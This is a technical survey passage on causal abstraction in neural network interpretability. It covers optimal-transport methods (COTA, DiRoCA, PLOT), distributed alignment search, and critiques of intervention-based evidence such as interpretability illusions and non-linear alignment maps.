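An IIA score comes from a sample of pairs. With four numbers from 1 to 100, hierarchical equality has 10⁸ inputs and 10¹⁶ pairs. If 1,000 random pairs all agree, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), or 3 × 10¹³ pairs. IIA also compares only outputs. As Chang and colleagues point out, a handle specifies how to intervene but does not map neural states to abstract values.

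Even agreement on every pair covers only the values that a site takes on real inputs. In the "x₁ and x₂" network, setting the first rotated coordinate to 2 while x₂ is 0 makes h₁ + h₂ equal 2.56, so the network outputs "true". The causal model outputs "false" for either value of V₁, so no choice of τ can make the two agree. Geiger and colleagues call this network's alignment a perfect abstraction, which is correct if the permitted interventions use only values that some input produces.

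Most real cases fall between perfect abstraction and none. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) formalizes these degrees of faithfulness and describes DAS, sparse autoencoders, steering and several other interpretability methods in the same terms.

### Transport between two causal models

Optimal transport was first used in causal abstraction for a different problem, in which both models are explicit. *Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions* (Felekis, Zennaro and colleagues, 2023) presents COTA, a method that learns a map from a detailed causal model to a coarser one. In the paper's simplest example, smoking causes tar and tar causes cancer in the detailed model, while smoking causes cancer directly in the coarse one. Both models include random noise, so each intervention produces a distribution over states. COTA requires both causal graphs, samples from these distributions,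 and a list that pairs each intervention on the detailed model with one on the coarse model.

The points that COTA matches are complete states, such as "smoker, tar, cancer". Each pair of interventions gives a transport problem between two distributions of states, so COTA computes one plan per pair and averages the plans into a single map. The cost of matching two states is the total number of interventions minus the number compatible with both states. Suppose there are three interventions: doing nothing, setting smoking to 0, and setting smoking to 1. The cost of matching two smoking states is then 3 − 2 = 1, and the cost of matching a smoking state with a non-smoking state is 3 − 1 = 2.

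The plans are related because their marginals come from the same two causal models. If 30% of people smoke and 6% are smokers with cancer, then forcing everyone to smoke gives a cancer rate of 0.06/0.30 = 20%, provided smoking has no causes in the model. COTA adds a penalty D for breaking rules of this kind:

minimise κ Σₙ ⟨C, Pₙ⟩ + λ Σₙ D(Pₙ, Pₙ₊₁) − μ Σₙ H(Pₙ),

where ⟨C, Pₙ⟩ is the transport cost of plan n, H is its entropy, and κ, λ and μ are weights. Felekis and colleagues prove that this problem is convex in all the plans together, and strictly convex when μ > 0. It therefore has a single solution and no misleading local optima, unlike Gromov–Wasserstein transport.

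However, the penalty depends only on the plans' row and column sums, which the marginal constraints already fix. As written, it is the same for every valid set of plans and cannot affect which set is optimal. The reported error did vary with λ, so the software may have enforced the marginals only loosely, or the balance between cost and entropy may have changed.

To test the map, they learned it from all but one pair of interventions, then measured how far the mapped distribution was from the correct one for the omitted pair. The table gives this difference as the Jensen–Shannon divergence for the best version of each method. LUCAS is a larger simulation of lung cancer.

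| | COTA | Separate plans without the penalty | One plan between averaged distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking example | 0.010 ± 0.005 | 0.013 ± 0.002 | 0.233 ± 0.142 |
| LUCAS | 0.263 ± 0.005 | 0.294 ± 0.008 | 0.294 ± 0.047 |

COTA's advantage over separate plans is small, and it almost disappears when Wasserstein distance measures the error. The cost based on interventions also did worse than a count of differing values when there were few interventions to learn from.

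The method also transferred data between two laboratories that study battery manufacturing. A regression trained with the transferred data had a mean squared error of 0.19, compared with 0.22 for an earlier method that needs fully specified causal models. This difference may have little to do with the learned maps, because the errors also differed (1.40 and 1.86) in the comparison that used no transferred data and therefore no map.

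A poor map can also have a low abstraction error. Suppose a map keeps each person's smoking status and assigns cancer at random, at the correct rate for that status. It reproduces the coarse model's distribution under every intervention on smoking, even though its cancer assignments don't depend on who has cancer. IIA would expose a comparable failure in a network because it checks the output for each pair of base and source inputs.

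Later work uses Wasserstein distances to make the map robust to changes in the noise distribution. In *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2025) learn a matrix T that converts detailed states to coarse ones. Their method, DiRoCA, minimises the worst-case error over all noise distributions within a chosen 2-Wasserstein distance of the estimated one. Transport here limits how much the noise distribution may change and no longer supplies the map. The paper proves an upper limit on the worst-case error and shows how large the distance must be to include the true distribution with high probability. For n samples and d > 2 variables in the larger model, that distance shrinks only as n^(−1/d).

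With heavy noise added to the battery data, DiRoCA's error was 297 ± 168, compared with 320 ± 148 for the same approach without robustness, so it is unclear whether robustness helped. On coloured images of digits, DiRoCA's error was 215, compared with 22,201 for the non-robust version. In the simulations with linear causal models, DiRoCA's error on clean data was slightly higher than the non-robust version's.

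Both COTA and DiRoCA start with named variables on each side and a known pairing of interventions. In a trained network, the researcher has to find that pairing, because nobody knows in advance which change to the activations corresponds to setting E₁ to 0. COTA also needs a row or column for every possible state, and even 20 binary units have over a million states. But a network is easier to experiment on than a factory or a patient, because the researcher can run any intervention on any input and observe the exact output without estimating a distribution.

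## Locating variables by matching the effects of interventions

Progressive Localization via Optimal Transport (PLOT) helps researchers decide where to look for a variable, using less compute than training distributed alignment search (DAS) in every layer. Chang and colleagues swap values at each variable in the causal model and at each candidate site in the network, and record how the output changes. They then use optimal transport to match the variables to the sites whose swaps have similar effects. Unlike COTA, the method of Felekis and colleagues, PLOT doesn't need a known pairing of interventions.

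Two extensions of DAS shorten the search in other ways. Boundless DAS learns how many dimensions the subspace needs, and HyperDAS trains a second network to pick the token position and the subspace. Both still rely on gradient descent, while PLOT only requires running the network with some activations swapped, unless the researcher adds DAS as a last step.

### Effect signatures

An effect signature describes what a swap does to the output over a fixed list of base and source pairs. For variable i and pair t, let

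Δᵢₜ = φ(output after swapping variable i) − φ(output on the base),

where φ turns an output into a list of numbers, such as the probability of each answer. Joining these lists for all pairs gives the variable's signature. Swapping site j in the network instead gives the site's signature. The causal model and the network may have nothing in common internally, but they have the same inputs and outputs, so their signatures lie in the same space.

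Hierarchical equality, where the output is 1 if E₁ and E₂ agree, gives a small example. Take two pairs:

- Pair 1 has base (1, 1, 2, 3) and source (1, 2, 2, 3), which changes E₁ from 1 to 0 and leaves E₂ at 0.
- Pair 2 has base (1, 2, 3, 3) and source (1, 2, 3, 4), which changes E₂ from 1 to 0 and leaves E₁ at 0.

The output is 0 on both bases. Swapping E₁ in pair 1 changes the output to 1, so the probability of answer 1 rises by 1 and the probability of answer 0 falls by 1. The swap has no effect in pair 2, because E₁ has the same value in the base and the source. The signature of E₁ is therefore (1, −1, 0, 0), and the signature of E₂ is (0, 0, 1, −1).

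Suppose swapping neuron A raises the probability of answer 1 by 0.9 in pair 1 and has no effect in pair 2. Its signature is (0.9, −0.9, 0, 0). PLOT uses squared distance as the cost, so the cost between A and E₁ is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, and the cost between A and E₂ is 0.9² + 0.9² + 1² + 1² = 3.62.

PLOT gives all variables equal mass and all sites equal mass, then solves a single entropic transport problem for all of them. The next table adds three more neurons to the example. Neuron C has no effect on the output. Neuron D stores the network's final answer, so swapping it makes the network output the source's answer, which is 1 in both pairs. The last two columns show how E₁'s mass of 0.5 spreads over the neurons, with ε = 0.5. The relaxed plan loosens only the marginal on the neurons, using a Kullback–Leibler penalty of weight β = 0.1.

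| Neuron | Signature | Cost to E₁ | Cost to E₂ | Mass from E₁, balanced | Mass from E₁, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, −0.9, 0, 0) | 0.02 | 3.62 | 0.250 | 0.457 |
| B | (0, 0, 0.9, −0.9) | 3.62 | 0.02 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| C (no effect) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0.125 | 0.015 |
| D (final answer) | (0.9, −0.9, 0.9, −0.9) | 1.64 | 1.64 | 0.125 | 0.027 |

Both plans send more of E₁'s mass to A than to any other neuron. The balanced plan must give each neuron a quarter of the total mass, so A can receive only half of E₁'s mass and the rest goes to C and D. The relaxed plan sends 91% of E₁'s mass to A.

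The choice of pairs also matters. With pair 1 alone, A and D would have the same signature, and no matching method could distinguish a neuron that stores E₁ from one that stores the answer.

### From a plan to a handle

A row of the plan ranks the sites for one variable but does not say how to change them. To build a handle, Chang and colleagues keep the K sites with the most mass and rescale their weights wⱼ to add up to 1. They then change the activation vector a on the base input to

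a(base) + λ Σⱼ wⱼ WⱼWⱼᵀ (a(source) − a(base)),

where the columns of Wⱼ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that make up site j, and λ is the strength of the intervention. If the site is a single neuron, WⱼWⱼᵀ simply selects that neuron's coordinate. With K = 1 and λ = 1, the handle is an ordinary swap. With two equally weighted neurons, λ = 1 moves each of them only halfway to its source value, and λ = 2 completes the swap. When the chosen sites lie in several layers, the changes start with the earliest layer, and each later change acts on activations that already include the earlier ones.

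The strength λ can be far greater than 1, the value for a full swap. In an example run from the paper's first version, the selected values for one equality variable were K = 1 and λ = 7.4. A neuron at 0.5 on the base and 0.2 on the source would then move to 0.5 − 7.4 × 0.3 = −1.72, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Such a handle can control the answer, but it does so by pushing the neuron to values it never takes in normal operation.

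The full procedure uses three separate sets of pairs:

1. On the fitting pairs, compute the signature of every variable and every site.
2. Solve the transport problem.
3. On the calibration pairs, try many combinations of K and λ for each variable and keep the most accurate handle.
4. On the test pairs, measure the accuracy of the chosen handles.

Because step 3 checks candidate handles against the network's behaviour, the transport plan only has to rank some good sites near the top.

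### From layers to subspaces

In Gemma-2-2B, even the last token of a prompt has 59,904 coordinates across all the layers. For models of this size, Chang and colleagues first treat each layer as a single site and select one layer for each variable. They then divide that layer into smaller sites and solve a new transport problem.

The smaller sites can be blocks of neighbouring coordinates or groups of principal components. Principal components are the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, and principal component analysis (PCA) finds them without any information about the causal model. Handles built from either kind of site are called direct handles because they involve no training. A researcher can also stop after selecting the layer and train DAS there, which is called guided DAS.

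### Equality and addition

The hierarchical equality networks have three layers of 16 units, so PLOT needs only one stage, which treats each of the 48 units as a site. The direct handles reach an average accuracy of 0.993, compared with 0.997 for DAS, over pairs that change a variable and pairs that leave it fixed. PLOT finds these handles in about 4 seconds, about 47 times faster than DAS, which takes 184 seconds.

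In the first version of the paper, the direct handles changed about four units on average. Direct handles can combine any units from any layers and push them beyond their source values, so this doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier result that groups of adjacent units in the first layer reached only 0.60 to 0.64 on the same task. The two results come from different networks and interventions, so they don't show that each equality variable has a few units of its own.

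Binary addition is harder. The causal model adds two four-bit numbers starting from the lowest bit, and its abstract variables are the three internal carries. In 0001 + 0001, for example, the lowest bits produce a carry, C₁ = 1, and the answer is 0010. Replacing C₁ with 0 changes the answer to 0000.

At each step, the recurrent network reads one bit of each number, updates a state vector of 8 or 16 units, and produces one bit of the sum from that vector. Networks of both sizes add all 256 pairs correctly. Each pair is used as a base input with 26 source inputs. Eight sources flip a single input bit, and the other 18 change particular carries.

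In the first stage, the sites are the four states, one after each step. An example run in the first version matched the three carries to the states after the first, second and third steps, which is where the network should need them. But swapping a whole state is too crude, because it can change more than the carry. Suppose the lowest bits are 1 and 1 in the base and 1 and 0 in the source. Replacing the carry must leave the lowest bit of the sum at 0, but swapping the whole state changes that bit to 1, because the network reads it from the same state.

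The best direct handles reach an accuracy of 0.936, and guided and full DAS both reach 0.991. The accuracy of direct handles depends heavily on the choice of coordinates. In the first version, using principal components instead of blocks of units raised it from 0.832 to 0.941 for the 16-unit networks, so the carries probably lie along directions that mix several units. In those experiments, guided DAS took 64 seconds and full DAS took 210. The first stage leaves one state out of four, so it can't make DAS much more than four times faster.

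### Multiple-choice questions

The largest experiment uses Gemma-2-2B and a task from *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods. A typical prompt says that a banana is yellow, asks what colour a banana is, and gives four options: A red, B blue, C yellow and D green. The causal model has two abstract variables: the answer pointer, which is the position of the correct colour (here 3), and the answer token, which is the letter at that position (here C).

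Each base has three kinds of source:

| Source prompt | Options | Answer after swapping the pointer | Answer after swapping the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours reordered | A green, B yellow, C red, D blue | B | B |
| Letters replaced | H red, T blue, P yellow, X green | C (unchanged) | P |
| Both | H green, T yellow, P red, X blue | B | T |

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists only 110 training, 50 validation and 50 public test prompts for this task. Chang and colleagues therefore generated 10,000 prompts in the same format and kept only pairs where Gemma answers both the base and source prompts correctly. They also score more strictly, requiring Gemma's most likely next token to be the right letter, whereas the benchmark accepts a longer continuation that contains it.

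The best direct handles, built from principal components, average 0.861 over the two variables, compared with 0.875 for guided DAS and 0.896 for full DAS. Full DAS searches for 510 minutes and trains 520 rotations, one for each combination of two variables, 26 layers and ten subspace sizes. Guided DAS trains 20 rotations and is about 20 times faster.

Chang and colleagues describe transport-only handles as "exceedingly fast" in the abstract listed by ICML. In the paper's first version, direct handles for this task took only about three minutes. In the revised version, the best ones take 67 minutes, because the calibration tries many more settings and runs on different hardware. They are now slower and less accurate than guided DAS, which takes about 25 minutes.

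The averages don't show the large difference between the two variables. The first row of the next table gives the average reported accuracy over the five runs when the whole layer that the first stage selects in each run is swapped.

| | Answer pointer | Answer token | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping the whole selected layer | 0.738 | 0.974 | 0.856 |
| Best direct handle | 0.764 | 0.958 | 0.861 |
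| Full DAS | 0.922 | 0.870 | 0.896 |

The direct handle scores far below DAS on the pointer but above it on the answer token. The answer token is the causal model's output, so replacing it with its source value always gives the source's answer. Any swap late enough in the network to copy that answer will succeed, even if it overwrites everything else in the layer. The token score is therefore weak evidence of whether a method can isolate a variable within a layer.

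DAS probably does worse on the token because the size of the handles is limited. The revised version allows at most 1,152 directions, half the width of a layer. In the first version, which allowed all 2,304, full DAS averaged 0.968 on the token. In the example run it used all of them, which amounts to swapping the whole layer.

The same limit has no effect on handles made of principal components. The 200 fitting pairs contain at most 400 activation vectors, which vary along at most 399 directions. A PCA handle can include all of them and so replace nearly everything that differs between the inputs.

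Locating the pointer is the more informative test, and there the direct handle scores only 0.026 higher than swapping the whole layer. Its score also varies widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.11. DAS gains much more by finding a subspace.

Even the pointer scores come from an incomplete test, because every test pair changes the variable being tested. When only the letters differ, as in the second row of the table of source prompts, swapping the pointer should leave the answer at C. A handle that copies the source's answer would wrongly give P, but the pointer's test set contains no such pairs. It does contain pairs in which both the colours and the letters differ, where copying also fails, but copying is correct on pairs in which only the colours differ. If these two kinds are equally common, a handle that only copies answers would score about 0.5 on the pointer.

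### Why balanced transport chose layer 6

The first stage succeeds on this task only when the marginal on the layers is relaxed. With balanced transport, Chang and colleagues selected layer 6 for the answer pointer in all five runs, and swapping that layer had an accuracy of 0.000. With the relaxed marginal, they selected layer 17 in three runs and layer 19 in two, with accuracies between 0.685 and 0.775. For the answer token, they selected layer 24 in every run with both versions.

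An accuracy of exactly zero suggests that the swap had no effect, because every pair changes the pointer and keeping the base's answer is always wrong. At layer 6, the last token's representation probably doesn't contain the information about the options yet. The researchers tested the six layers with the most mass and kept the most accurate one, so the other five presumably scored zero as well.

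Chang and colleagues attribute the failure to the marginals. Each of the two variables has mass 1/2, and each of the 26 layers must receive 1/26, so each variable has to fill the equivalent of 13 layers with its mass, whether or not that many layers represent it.

The formula for the entropic plan shows how this affects the ranking. Let Cⱼ be the cost between layer j and the pointer, and C′ⱼ the cost between layer j and the token. The share of layer j's mass that comes from the pointer is

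1 / (1 + r exp((Cⱼ − C′ⱼ)/ε)),

where r is the same for every layer. Since every layer receives the same total mass, the pointer's ranking depends only on the difference between the two costs. Suppose one layer has a cost of 1.0 to the pointer and 0.9 to the token, and another has costs of 4.0 and 4.2. The pointer sends more mass to the second layer, which resembles neither variable, because that layer is a slightly worse match for the token. The same thing happened in the four-neuron example, where the balanced plan gave C and D equal mass despite their different costs.

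This could easily happen here. Many source prompts use new letters, and swapping in their activations may shift the output away from the letters A to D even at layers that mainly carry the pointer. The effects at these layers would then resemble the token's more than the pointer's, and the pointer would be matched to early layers where swapping has no effect.

Relaxing the marginal on the layers allows poor matches to receive little mass, so the absolute cost matters again. The marginal on the variables stays fixed, so a variable that the network doesn't use still sends its full mass somewhere, and only the calibration accuracy can show that the match is bad.

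### How much transport contributes

The relaxation that fixes the first stage also makes the method less like optimal transport. As β approaches zero, the layers no longer compete for a fixed amount of mass, and each variable independently spreads its mass in proportion to exp(−Cᵢⱼ/ε). If all the site signatures have the same length, the sites rank in the same order as under cosine similarity.

The default signature in the multiple-choice experiment usually meets that condition. It is called family-wise because it averages the effects on the 26 letters within each of the three kinds of pair. It then subtracts the mean over the letters, rescales each of the three averages to length 1 and joins them.

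Chang and colleagues tested two alternatives to transport. One scores each site by the cosine similarity between signatures. The other doesn't use signatures and scores each site by the accuracy on the fitting pairs when only that site is swapped. Both turn the scores into weights with a softmax. All the methods in the next table first select a layer and then blocks of coordinates within it.

| Matching method | Signature | Pointer | Token | Average | Minutes |
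|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed transport | Family-wise | 0.763 | 0.903 | 0.833 | 49.1 |
| Cosine similarity | Family-wise | 0.696 | 0.904 | 0.800 | 15.6 |
| Relaxed transport | KL | 0.825 | 0.899 | 0.862 | 40.9 |
| Cosine similarity | KL | 0.758 | 0.903 | 0.831 | 16.5 |
| Direct accuracy | None | 0.785 | 0.921 | 0.853 | 23.8 |

Transport beats cosine similarity by about 0.03 with either signature, and the whole difference comes from the pointer. A larger search may explain part of this advantage, because transport tries four values of β and so has 704 candidate handles per variable in the second stage, compared with 176 for cosine similarity. Direct accuracy falls between the two transport results, and its difference from the better one is well within the variation between runs.

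Transport doesn't reduce the number of network runs in the first stage either. Computing the signatures requires swapping every layer on every fitting pair, and the same runs show how often each swap gives the right answer. The first stage's task is also fairly easy, because it has to include just one suitable layer among six candidates. Six layers picked at random would include at least one of layers 17 to 19 about 56% of the time.

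Masking, another competing method, is described in *MIB* as learning which coordinates or components to swap by maximising accuracy on training pairs. Applied to principal components, it averaged 0.857 in 15 minutes. The best direct handle under the default signature averaged 0.861 in 67 minutes, with a standard deviation of 0.053 between runs. Masking requires gradient descent, but on this task it is about as accurate as the direct handles and much faster.

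Chang and colleagues prefer transport because it matches all the variables in one constrained problem, allows some sites to go unmatched, and has a well-developed theory. These are reasonable grounds for using it, but the experiments don't show that transport in particular makes the method fast. Most of the speed probably comes from not having to train hundreds of rotations.

The choice of signature has as much effect as the choice between transport and cosine similarity. The KL signature does not record which letter becomes more likely. For a variable, it records 1 for each pair on which the swap changes the answer and 0 for the others. For a site, it records 1 − exp(−D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's output distributions with and without the swap. A site that changes the answer on the right pairs, but to the wrong letter, can therefore look like a perfect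 match, though calibration would reveal the error.

The family-wise signature keeps the letters but averages effects across pairs, so if the right answer moves from A to B in one pair and from B to A in another, the two effects cancel. Swapping the pointer always gives one of the base's own letters, so with options A to D and evenly spread answers, the average effect is close to zero. Rescaling then magnifies any remaining imbalance. This may explain why the pointer's accuracy varies much more between runs with the family-wise signature (a standard deviation of 0.103) than with the KL signature (0.030).

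Chang and colleagues also skipped the first stage and matched the variables directly to small sites across all 26 layers. This caused a much larger loss than changing the matching method did.

| Sites | Signature | One stage | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks of coordinates | Family-wise | 0.5955 | 0.8330 |
| Blocks of coordinates | KL | 0.0085 | 0.8620 |
| Principal components | Family-wise | 0.8380 | 0.8610 |
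| Principal components | KL | 0.4840 | 0.8655 |

The collapse to 0.0085 probably happens because swapping a small block barely changes the output. The block's KL signature is then close to zero whichever variable it carries, so the costs hardly distinguish the sites. The family-wise signature rescales weak effects, which preserves their direction but can magnify noise. Within a well-chosen layer, the signature matters less because many candidate sites there have a useful effect. Matching in stages is both more accurate and faster than one-stage matching, which took about two hours.

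### Guided DAS on other tasks

*PLOT-DAS*, a submission to the *MIB* benchmark, applies the guided method to more tasks. It uses transport to select layers and then token positions. It trains DAS at two to six sites per variable, compared with 72 for the standard DAS baseline. Its results were within the variation between DAS runs in 5 of the 11 comparisons that used intervention accuracy.

The method's scores varied widely. On Gemma-2-2B, it scored 0.955 for the answer pointer in the colour task and 0.856 for the continent of a city, but only 0.615 for the city's country. Countries have many more possible values than continents, and the documentation lists outputs with many values as a weakness of the site selection. The method scored 0.448 for the carry in two-digit addition, although that run used quick trial settings.

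The submission's highest score on Gemma, 0.999 for the answer to school science questions, comes from the last token at layer 25. Transport did not select that site, so the score doesn't measure how well the selected sites work. The sites where the submission trained DAS scored between 0.04 and 0.79. The benchmark also tests untrained positions in the submitted layers, where it swaps the whole activation vector. In Gemma's last layer, this swap copies the source's answer.

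## When an intervention succeeds for the wrong reason

When a handle scores well on test pairs, it is tempting to conclude that the network computes the variable at the sites the handle changes. That conclusion needs more than the score. It also assumes that:

1. the effects on the output distinguish this variable and these sites from the alternatives,
2. the search for the handle was restricted enough that it could have failed,
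3. the handle works through mechanisms that the network uses when nobody intervenes, and
4. no rival explanation fits equally well, and the explanation also holds on other inputs.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, call premises like these identification assumptions, a term from econometrics, and argue that interpretability papers should state and test them. They checked ten papers on circuits, SAEs, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section on its assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without saying what else the claim requires, and three more did so with caveats. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and one person coded them all, so the counts don't measure the whole field. A follow-up covered 30 papers, but its coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which can't show whether a paper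 states its assumptions in the main text.

### Sites with the same effects

Output effects can fail to single out a site, as in this invented example. The input is three bits, a, b and c. The causal model sets V to 1 if a and b are both 1, and to 0 otherwise, then outputs 1 if V differs from c. A network solves the task with three units in successive layers: p copies a, q computes "a and b", and r copies q. The network then compares r with c. The table shows the output after each swap.

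| Base (a, b, c) | Source | No swap | Swap V in the causal model | Swap p | Swap q | Swap r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On the first two pairs, all three units have the same effect signature as V. Only the third pair shows that p is the wrong unit. Swapping p gives a wrong answer only when a is 1 in the source and b differs between the base and the source. If b is 1 on 99% of inputs and a is 1 on half of them, this happens in about 1% of random pairs. Swapping p would then give an IIA of about 99%, even though p doesn't hold the variable.

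Because r always equals q, no pair can separate them. Entropic transport gives the two units equal mass, which could make V look spread across both. The result supports the claim that V is present at each unit, but only q computes V.

To rule out units like p, a researcher has to list the rival variables and include pairs on which they disagree. Adding more random pairs may not help if such pairs are rare. To separate q from r, the researcher can swap q while holding r at its base value. The output stays the same, so q affects it only through r. Swapping r while holding q fixed still changes the output.

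### Alignment maps that fit any network

DAS searches only for rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one, and a network might store a variable in a curved form that no rotation can isolate. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, therefore allow any invertible function in place of the rotation. They prove that some function then gives a perfect IIA for any algorithm and any network, under five assumptions:

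- The set of inputs is finite or countable, as it is for texts and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activation vectors in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some activation vector that leads to it.
- The order of the algorithm's steps fits the order of the network's layers.
- Both the algorithm and the network solve the task.

Hierarchical equality shows roughly why this is true. Take the base (1, 1, 2, 2) and the source (1, 2, 3, 3). An unrestricted map can rewrite each activation vector as the value of E₁ and a code that identifies the whole input. Swapping in the source's E₁ pairs E₁ = 0 with the code for the base, a combination that no input produces. The inverse map can therefore send it to any unused activation vector, including one that the later layers turn into the required answer, 0. The map works like a lookup table that holds the right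 answer to every swap. An unrestricted map could do the same for an algorithm that the network doesn't use.

Trainable maps come close to this. Sutter and colleagues used a reversible neural network as the map. On the hierarchical equality task, rotations did much worse in the third layer than in the first, as Geiger and colleagues had found. The non-linear map scored almost perfectly in every layer, so its scores no longer showed where the equality variables are. With the most complex map, even networks with random weights reached an IIA of over 80%. However, the score for a causal model that stores the first object stayed near 50% with every map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of the trained map.

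They also tested the Pythia language models on indirect object identification, in which a model completes a sentence such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to" with "Mary". The abstract variable records the order in which the names appear. The non-linear map reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models of every size tested. In the largest model, which has 410 million parameters, the map's IIA was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. Rotations came close to 100% only once this model was fully trained.

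Another of their experiments suggests testing the map on sentences with names that were absent from the training sentences. The non-linear map's IIA was low on these sentences. Ordinary held-out pairs don't reveal this kind of overfitting because they reuse the same names in new combinations.

Allowing only linear maps reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Linear maps sometimes had an IIA above the model's accuracy on the task, so the map itself may have learned part of the task. The restriction could also hide variables that a network stores non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear form, but reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable this way. That is some reason to prefer linear maps for language models, though researchers have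 mostly looked for linear representations. Sutter and colleagues leave the choice to be made case by case.

### What calibration can still fit

PLOT's direct handles have much less freedom than these maps. Chang and colleagues fix the candidate sites before matching starts and don't train a map to produce the causal model's answers, so the handles can't become lookup tables.

Calibration restores some of the freedom to search for a handle that works. For hierarchical equality, it chooses among 16 options for the number of sites, 16 strengths and 6 values of ε, giving up to 1,536 candidate handles for each variable. On the larger tasks, it also chooses the layer and the size of the sites. Testing on separate pairs reveals whether a handle was selected by luck, but not whether it reliably controls the output by an abnormal route. Guided DAS adds more freedom by training a rotation as well.

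A good control would repeat the whole search, including the calibration, on a network with random weights. A second control would keep the trained network but use a causal model known to be wrong. The baseline may be above chance, since Sutter and colleagues cite earlier work in which causal abstraction methods sometimes scored above chance on random networks.

### Directions the network doesn't normally use

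A handle can also give the right answer by activating something that is normally inactive. The simplest example in Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, is a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units are h = (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The first unit equals x but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero, so only the third carries x to the output.

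With base 1 and source 5, the hidden vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping h₃ changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. Suppose we swap the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ instead. The base and source differ along this direction only because of h₁, but the swap spreads the difference over both units and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which is also correct, but the swap produces it by setting h₂ to a value that no input gives it. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

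DAS can find such directions because it searches all directions for an effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues applied DAS to GPT-2 on the indirect object identification task, looking for a single direction that encodes which name comes first. They searched the hidden units of one feed-forward layer that an earlier analysis had found unimportant for this task, and also the residual stream just after that layer. They tested each direction by removing the component that later weights map to zero and swapping activations along the remainder.

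The next table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name over the wrong one. A reduction above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average after the swap.

| What was swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden units of the feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the feed-forward layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
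| The same direction without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Removing the ignored part eliminates most of the feed-forward direction's effect but almost none of the residual-stream direction's effect. Swapping the whole feed-forward layer also has almost no effect, so the large effect of one direction within it is suspicious.

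Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), including several developers of DAS, dispute this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They treat an accuracy of 4.2% as a failure to find anything, since GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right. They add that the preference can fall by half without changing any answer, for example when the probability of the correct name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues argue that the preference still matters because several parts of the network contribute to the answer, and three parts with this much influence would together change it. Both points are reasonable, since the feed-forward direction would fail a test based on IIA but could still mislead someone who measures only the preference.

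Wu and colleagues also argue that the test can reject a genuine direction. In the copying network, the part of h₃ that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Using this vector for the swap gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. But the result depends on the vector's length. Swaps normally use a vector of length 1, and rescaling this one to that length gives 5. The same test on the illusory direction also gives 5. Without the rescaling, h₃ keeps 20% of its effect and the illusory direction keeps 40%, so neither version of the test can identify the genuine direction in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between genuine and illusory directions is artificial here, because rotating the hidden units exchanges their roles. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the feed-forward layer has 768 outputs instead of one.

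The two groups mostly disagree about whether to call the effect an illusion. The direction is normally idle, which matters for the claim that the network uses it to compute its answer but may not matter to someone who only wants to control the output.

Direct handles are less prone to this problem than DAS. A handle made of individual neurons moves each neuron by a multiple of the difference between its base and source values, so h₂ stays at zero at any strength. The activations in the copying network have only one principal component, (1, 0, 1), and swapping it gives the natural vector (5, 0, 5). A large strength can still push neurons far outside their normal range.

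*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that unnatural activations are common with many kinds of intervention. They can be harmless or harmful, depending on how the rest of the network responds. The vector (3, 2, 1) contains both kinds. No input gives h₁ = 3 together with h₃ = 1, but this is harmless because the output ignores h₁. The value h₂ = 2 is harmful because it produces the whole effect. Checking each unit's range isn't enough to detect unnatural vectors, since no input produces (5, 0, 1) even though each value is normal for its unit.

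Researchers can check whether an intervention succeeded for the wrong reason by measuring how far the changed activations are from the nearest natural ones, and by testing whether the handle still works at a strength of 1. They can also compare the later layers' activations after the intervention with those on a suitable real input. In hierarchical equality, for example, setting E₁ to 0 on the base (1, 1, 2, 2) should make the later layers resemble their state on an input such as (1, 3, 2, 2).

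### Explanations that hold only on some inputs

Even when a handle works through normal mechanisms, more than one explanation may fit. Sutter and colleagues cite work by Maxime Méloux and others showing that many algorithms can align with the same network. Some of these explanations are compatible because they describe the same computation in different detail, as a causal model with both equality variables and one with only E₁ can. Rival explanations become a problem when they predict different results for a new input or intervention, and researchers can choose between them by testing that case.

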